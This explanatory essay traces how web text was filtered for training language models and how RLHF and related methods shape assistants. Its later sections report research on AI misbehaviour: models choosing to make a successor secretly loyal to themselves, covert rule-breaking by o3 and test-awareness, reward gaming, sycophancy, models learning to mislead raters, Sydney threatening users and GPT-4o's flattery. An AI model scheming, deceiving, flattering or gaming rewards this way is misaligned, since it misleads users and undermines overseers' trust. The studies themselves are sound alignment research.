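GPT-3 was to read 300 billion tokens, and even an enlarged WebText had only 19 billion. OpenAI therefore went back to Common Crawl and trained a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, to find the good pages. The classifier learned to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from examples of good text, for which OpenAI used WebText along with Wikipedia and some books. It then gave every page a score, s, between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the good examples. The filter drew a random number for each page and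 kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. With OpenAI's settings, this works out as

probability of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

A page with a perfect score always stayed. One that scored 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of staying, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6 percent chance, and one that scored zero had about 1 chance in 500, so the random draw let in a few pages that looked nothing like WebText. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) estimates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7 percent of the data.

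Even after that, Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens in the collection. It made up only 60 percent of the tokens used to train GPT-3, because OpenAI repeated the sources it trusted more. Training went through Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages about three times each, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

Gao found that filtering web text more strictly can make the resulting model worse, although people had assumed that a stricter filter always leaves better text. OpenAI had not released its filter, so Gao built a similar one and ran it at several settings, which discarded from 41 to 93 percent of the pages. Gao then trained a separate model with 1.3 billion weights on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter, and on almost every task a looser filter gave a better model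 than the strictest one.

The likely reason is that the classifier measured resemblance to Reddit-linked pages, which is only a rough proxy for quality. Gao found that the share of text resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of pages, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Books and medical abstracts are presumably worth reading, but they don't look much like the pages Reddit users link to. We can't conclude that OpenAI discarded too much, because Gao does not expect the exact thresholds to apply to other classifiers and datasets.

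### What Common Crawl is for

Common Crawl is a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed its director and main engineer in 2023. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl after leaving Google because he worried that Google's huge store of data would make the company a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of data that only search engines could collect. For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers in various fields, and it had one employee at about the time of GPT-3.

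This purpose explains why the archive contains so much that AI developers have to remove. The director told Baack that someone might want to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country, and could not if Common Crawl had deleted it.

People often call the archive a copy of the internet, which its staff deny. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen pages mainly by the *harmonic centrality* of their domain, meaning the website they belong to. The standard formula is

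centrality of a domain = Σ 1/d

where the sum runs over all other domains, and d is the number of links one must follow to get from each of them to this one. A domain with 100 others linking directly to it and 1,000 more at two steps' distance scores 100 + 1,000/2, or 600. Domains with high scores are more likely to get into a crawl, and more of their pages get in.

Common Crawl stops each monthly crawl at about three billion pages because its director believes going further would mostly add junk. Its list of known addresses had 25 billion entries in August 2023, so a monthly crawl covers roughly an eighth of them. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and other large social networks block the crawler, as do a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*.

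Developers then filter this selection further. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, filtered Common Crawl with a classifier that used OpenWebText2 as its example of good text, and other developers have reused the filtered text. OpenAI's rule about Reddit votes thus continued to influence training data after OpenAI had stopped relying on Reddit for most of its text. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and that some of its communities are toxic. For C4, another popular version, Google removed every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, which also removed harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people.

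Common Crawl also became hard to leave out. In 2021 and 2022, an international project called BigScience assembled a more open and multilingual collection of text. The project still included filtered Common Crawl because omitting it would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. The need for comparable results also keeps researchers using old benchmarks.

### Licensed text, synthetic text and filtered text

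Much of the web is under copyright, and many authors and publishers have sued AI developers for using their work. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could train models using only text that is in the public domain or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, scientific papers, computer code, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They trained two models of seven billion weights on this text, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. Both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

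This is the best evidence that a general crawl was unnecessary for models of that size. But the Llama models date from 2023, and developers have since trained on much more text. At roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens before cleaning, while some of the recent hybrid models trained on as many as 36 trillion. The Common Pile also draws partly on Common Crawl. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 of its crawls for openly licensed pages and checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

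Synthetic text is an alternative to scraped text, but it still depends on the web indirectly. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft trained small models partly on textbooks that another language model had written for the purpose, and that model had itself learned from the web. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that is free to license.

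Two other proposals still train on web text but change what the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) showed that careful filtering before pretraining can leave a model ignorant of chosen dangerous subjects. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2023 to build human preferences into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites that proposal among a large body of work suggesting that developers can make models more robustly aligned by intervening before post-training.

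### A model that stopped reading in 1930

A more drastic experiment used no web text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. (Radford is the first author of the GPT-2 paper.) They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works from that year had expired.

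Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web text. The two models did similarly well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, partly because many of the questions concern things that had not happened or did not exist in 1930. When the researchers removed those questions, the gap roughly halved.

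They suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from differences in subject matter and from bad scanning. All of talkie's text began on paper, and older scanning software makes so many mistakes that a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* can come out as near gibberish. In a separate experiment, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw scans achieved 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Scanning errors clearly reduce performance, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap between talkie and its twin they account for.

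Levine and colleagues showed models that had never read any code a few examples of Python, then gave them a hundred attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than the web-trained models, though the larger ones did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best answer, talkie took a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and turned it into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

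The experiment did not fully exclude modern influence. Some later text slipped through the filters, so talkie has a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Its conversational style is also partly modern. Levine and colleagues first trained it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers, and an earlier version answered in numbered lists after this training. Neither problem seems large enough to explain how well talkie handles language and numbers.

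In April 2026 the team hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. It estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. The larger model does not seem to have appeared on schedule, since InternetUA's *Не знає про комп'ютери, але пише код* (2026) still described talkie as a 13-billion-weight model on 28 September. In October Wilkowski (2026) wrote in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that there was still too little historical text ready to use for really large models. The two estimates could both be right, because printed text is of little use for training until someone has transcribed it properly.

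### What the web teaches models about AI

A model trained on the modern web learns far more about AI than one trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. Its training data includes stories about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. If an assistant's behaviour partly reflects the text about AI assistants in its training data, some of this text could make it behave worse.

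Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of words to find documents about AI, which made up 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, written as news stories, lectures, research papers and film plots. One of these two was given documents in which AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other was given documents in which they behaved well.

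The test consisted of 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before any post-training:

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
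|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on the article questions, writing about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The 9 percent could therefore reflect training on the situations in the test. The textbook column is more persuasive because the rate fell just as far there, even though they wrote no documents for those questions.

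The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model answering at random between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent could reflect almost no preference. Adding bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The drop after removing documents about AI does suggest that ordinary web text pushes a model toward misalignment, but adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no examples of such decisions.

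All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on preferences between answers. Some of this material concerned safety, but mostly toxic content and misuse by people rather than deception by AI. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although a simple theory of imitation predicts the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

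Developers can get most of the benefit without training a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues tried adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, which took about a tenth as many tokens. The finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were spread throughout. The models with added documents lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability, but some losses were larger. The model trained on the documents throughout fell from 66 to 55 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

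### When later training disagrees

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which this sort of training fails. They invented a world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter. Under the charter, which contains no mention of cost, each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the least work that year. They midtrained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an existing model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and a second version on documents about clerks who maximise profit.

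After some general training in following instructions, both versions learned the job from 8,192 examples. In every example the charter and the profit motive pointed to the same crew, so the examples were compatible with either motive. The test used voyages where the two motives disagreed, and each version mostly did what it had read about. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive:

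| Documents read in midtraining | Followed them after ambiguous examples | Followed them after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Clerks who maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

This result is less strange than the "2 percent" makes it sound, because the other 98 percent of examples gave no evidence about which motive was right, and all the examples that did favoured the wrong one. Still, a developer with millions of training examples can't be sure that none of them reward the wrong motive, and the damage here was hard to spot. Although the model now chose profit, its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it about as often as before.

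Midtraining also only partly taught the model rules that later training left out. When the job examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a version that had not been trained on documents about the charter. This was a real gain, but the model was still too unreliable for the job. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing clerks applying those two rules with documents that only described them.

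The later training method also mattered. In a test on another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the job training used examples to imitate, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

### Why the two results are compatible

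Tice and colleagues' post-training was mostly about other subjects and did not reward the misaligned choices in their test. Baines and colleagues trained their models on the task they tested and deliberately included conflicting examples. Tice and colleagues also added more text, about 5.5 billion tokens while building a small model, whereas Baines and colleagues added 190 million to a much larger existing model. Tice and colleagues measured which action a model picks in a short question, where it gives up nothing by choosing well. Baines and colleagues' clerks had a competing motive, and after training on the conflicting examples, they made the charter's choice less often the more expensive it was.

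Both experiments support the view that documents can give a model a default, which it tends to follow where later training doesn't settle the matter. Neither gives evidence that this default can survive later training that contradicts it.

The effect of a small amount of text may not last through later training on unrelated topics. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on about 3,000 documents that linked AI to compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 further examples unrelated to animals. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times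 as many tokens, which may be why their effect lasted, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The leading laboratories have also reported mixed results. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training a model on documents about its intended principles improved its behaviour on new tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In work they cite from OpenAI, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. They add that companies may have better methods than they publish. Adding such documents takes few resources, so developers have good reason to do it for now, though they have little reason to relax any other safeguard as a result.

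### Much text, web text and this web text

Learning from a great deal of text seems nearly necessary. The alternatives in 2019 were labelled tasks and dialogue with a teacher. Weston and others defended them, but both required people to produce material faster than was practical. Even talkie, which was trained without web text, needed 260 billion tokens, nearly as many as GPT-3.

Web text is a harder case. One argument that it was bound to become the default is that Google, Microsoft, Meta and eventually OpenAI all built their own crawlers. Without Common Crawl, the richest developers would probably still have trained on the web, because it was the only source that was huge, varied and nearly free. The Common Pile and talkie show that other text can produce fairly capable models, but both came years later, and neither has been tested with anything larger than a small modern model. Most of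 the Common Pile's sources already existed in 2019, so a determined group could perhaps have built something like it then, but I know of no one who proposed it at the time as a way to match the web.

OpenAI's method of selecting web pages became the default, but it was a contested choice. Other developers filtered Common Crawl with hand-written rules, or kept the pages that an existing language model predicted neither too well nor too badly. OpenAI's approach probably spread because GPT-3 worked so well, and Gao's results give no reason to think that resemblance to pages popular on Reddit was the best measure of quality. What models read about AI was hardly a choice, since developers mostly took whatever the web contained. Tice and colleagues' four models give a fairly equal comparison of that default with three alternatives, at a small scale, and the default did worse than two of them.

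Replacing a whole collection of text would mean repeating pretraining, and it would make new models harder to compare with old ones, as BigScience feared. Changing a small part of the collection takes much less computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, but a developer who already has a pretrained model can add the documents in the last 1 percent of a run.

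## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Since 2022 most developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to help turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers that people would prefer. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work at OpenAI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued over whether other developers would have adopted it anyway.

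### Comparisons, rewards and a penalty for drifting

Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate good answers, often written by people. They then have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which is best. They ask for comparisons because people find it hard to score answers consistently.

Next they fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. The formula that connects these numbers to people's choices comes from a 1952 article by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

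P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that half of people will prefer A. A gap of 1 means that about 73 percent will, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

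Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log(probability of the choice the person made), which is cross-entropy again. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B, so improbable choices change the rewards more.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones people compared, and a model trained for reward alone can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

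R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that only two answers are possible. A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, but the starting model writes A only 20 percent of the time. With perfect training, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^(1/β):

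| β | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With β at 0.5, training stops when the model gives the preferred answer 65 percent of the time. At that point both answers have the same penalised reward, about 1.41, so the model can't gain by shifting further. When the penalty is weak, even a modest preference for one answer leads the model to give it almost every time.

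### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained simple systems on human ratings since at least 2009. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the idea work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true score. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring formula, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that the labour for about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

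The low cost mattered because most machine learning researchers had thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgments, as Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. A mid-2017 prototype with an LSTM language model did not look promising enough to expand. The method needed a better language model, and GPT-2, a pretrained transformer, became available two years later.

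*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Training models to summarise articles took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The models became "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the article. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seem to have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences.

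The team then supervised its raters more closely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with this feedback, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods for models with 6.7 billion weights.

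*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. The resulting model was called InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

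OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

### One scale for everyone

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind RLHF back to seventeenth-century logic and lists the assumptions RLHF depends on. RLHF assumes that people have preferences at all, that any preference can be measured as a number, and that one model can represent many people by pooling their preferences. A minority of economists doubt that such measurement is feasible, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy praise but still wish an assistant gave less of it.

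The assumption about pooling can fail even if everyone's preferences are clear and stable. Suppose that three raters rank a brief answer, a detailed one and a cautious one:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Brief | Detailed | Cautious |
| Rater 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Brief |
| Rater 3 | Cautious | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because the brief answer's reward would have to be higher than itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, though the raters split two to one each time. Lambert and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short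 list of reasonable conditions.

Ordinary disagreement among raters probably causes more problems than preference cycles do. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is log(60/40), or 0.41. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, a model that began by writing each answer half the time will end up writing A 98 percent of the time. The 40 percent of raters who prefer B will then almost never get it.

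There is some evidence that pooling works reasonably well for everyday requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models fitted to the choices of four-fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4 percent of the time and the other contractors' choices 69.6 percent of the time. But the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had passed the same screening test, and most comparisons had only one judge. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well pooling works for people with very different values, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have captured human values in general.

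*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the pooling problem is structural, so better data cannot fix it. This holds for the three raters above. The problem is less serious for matters of taste, because a developer can let users choose between a brief and a detailed style, but it is serious for rules that everyone has to share, such as which requests a model should refuse.

### Was RLHF bound to happen?

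Christiano wrote the 2023 post to answer critics who thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

Habryka answered in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Habryka also did not think other companies had been about to do the same, arguing that among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. This overlooks DeepMind, which used RLHF in 2022 for GopherCite and Sparrow. But Geoffrey Irving, who had run the language work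 at OpenAI before Christiano took it over, had moved to DeepMind by then, so DeepMind's work was not clearly independent of OpenAI's either.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. On this view, a version trained only on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted that, because writing enough of them would have been laborious and would have given developers less control over, for example, whether the chatbot said something offensive, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

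Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and the later text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had tried conversations with the older model and found ChatGPT much better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI used the best data it had for each model, so the data probably differed too. The older model had also already benefited from human feedback in another form, because its training examples included not just human writing but also answers from other models that people had given the top mark of 7 out of 7.

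The other case was Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which soon insulted and threatened users. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. But the writer Gwern Branwen had only guessed that Sydney was released without RLHF, and Microsoft's first remedy, limiting conversations to five turns, involved no training. Sydney is therefore very weak evidence for either side.

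InstructGPT provides a better test. The largest version beat a supervised model of the same size in 73 percent of comparisons. However, the supervised model had learned from 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from rankings for another 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues did not report what would have happened if the contractors had used the time they spent ranking to write more examples.

Some later evidence favours Christiano. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. The two systems had different base models, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows that imitation could produce a competitive chatbot. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert objects that a few thousand examples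 can improve conversation without improving harder skills. Lambert adds that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that early adopters did better.

So imitation alone would probably have produced a popular chatbot, though perhaps a less polished one. Christiano never denied that this work made RLHF arrive earlier, and thought a head start was the point. The disagreement was mostly about how large the head start was and whether it was good, which the two natural experiments can't show. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

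### Preferences without a reward model

RLHF as OpenAI practised it is complicated, because a developer has to train a separate reward model and then keep generating and scoring new answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, runs the drift-penalty calculation backwards. If a perfectly trained model has moved from one set of probabilities to another, one can work out which rewards would have moved it there:

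r_A − r_B = β × log(odds of A over B after training / odds before)

In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the odds of A rose from 20:80 to 65:35. This gives 0.5 × log(1.85 / 0.25), which is 1, the correct reward gap. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward gap. Training can then adjust the language model directly, without a reward model, until its probabilities account for people's choices.

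DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57 percent for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. According to Lambert, no one released an impressive model trained with DPO until the autumn of 2023, because developers first had to discover that it needs a much lower learning rate. Meta later used DPO for its Llama 3 models.

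Hamish Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, while better preference data improved some results by up to 8 points. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter less than the quality of the preference data. PPO's small advantage may come from generating new answers during training for the reward model to score, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set.

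### Written principles instead of raters

Other methods replace some of the human raters with a written document. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Yuntao Bai and colleagues, 2022) began with a short list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests according to these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used reinforcement learning as before. Human raters still judged helpfulness, but no human labelled answers as harmful or harmless.

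*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists the promised advantages of AI feedback as more data, harder tasks and better performance. Harrison Lee and colleagues tested performance in *RLAIF* (2023). On summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a supervised model 71 percent of the time, and the model trained on human feedback to the supervised model 73 percent of the time. When people compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. In a dialogue test, people judged 88 percent of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76 percent with human feedback and 64 percent with supervised fine-tuning alone. AI feedback also cost much less than human feedback.

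A written constitution lets outsiders read and criticise what a developer is aiming for, which they can't do with thousands of private comparisons. But the AI judge that applies the constitution learned to interpret its words from human text, and often from earlier human feedback, so it may share the mistakes of the model it judges.

OpenAI went further with *Deliberative Alignment* (Melody Guan and colleagues, 2024), which teaches a model the text of a specification and trains it to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. The developers show a model the rules, collect its reasoning and answers, and keep the good ones. They then train the model on these examples with the rules removed, so it has to remember the rules. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge model that can see the rules supplies the reward.

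*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest results. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research taught OpenAI's o3 model a short specification against acting covertly, then tested it in situations unlike those in its training. The rate of covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Part of that drop may have occurred because the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested, which makes models behave better. The specification also has to cover the right cases, so this method makes a developer's values explicit but doesn't show that they are good.

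### Two ideas that never became standard

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is related to the approach in the 2017 experiments but more ambitious. It is a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour. This gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the plan's worth will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

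Christiano and colleagues described RLHF as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. The full version is much harder to compute, and people don't always know what is good for them, so a machine that trusts them completely will make mistakes. *The Specification Trap* reports that the industry has largely moved past such games, but research continues. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a building task in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. People who used it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. This is encouraging, but the task is far simpler than what people ask of a chatbot.

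*Debate* is a proposed way to judge questions that raters can't judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei tried this in 2018 with handwritten digits. A judge program that saw only six pixels identified 59 percent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 percent when two debaters took turns revealing them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one.

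Those judges had a short text and a question with a known answer. Nobody has shown that debate works as well for training a leading model on questions whose answers no one knows. Debate was also more a planned successor to RLHF than a competitor, since Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

RLHF depends on raters recognising good work. InstructGPT sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. It listed the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at impact as one of the unpredictable factors, although that distance is zero. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward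 humility.

Human feedback can reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people who compared answers tended to favour those that matched a user's existing views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF did not make a model more accurate on difficult reading questions. Instead, the model learned to argue more convincingly, and people with limited time became 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers.

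Training a language model for longer on a flawed reward can eventually make its outputs worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, its score from that reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

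The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users lavishly and endorsed obviously bad ideas. In screenshots users posted, it congratulated someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, results from its automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

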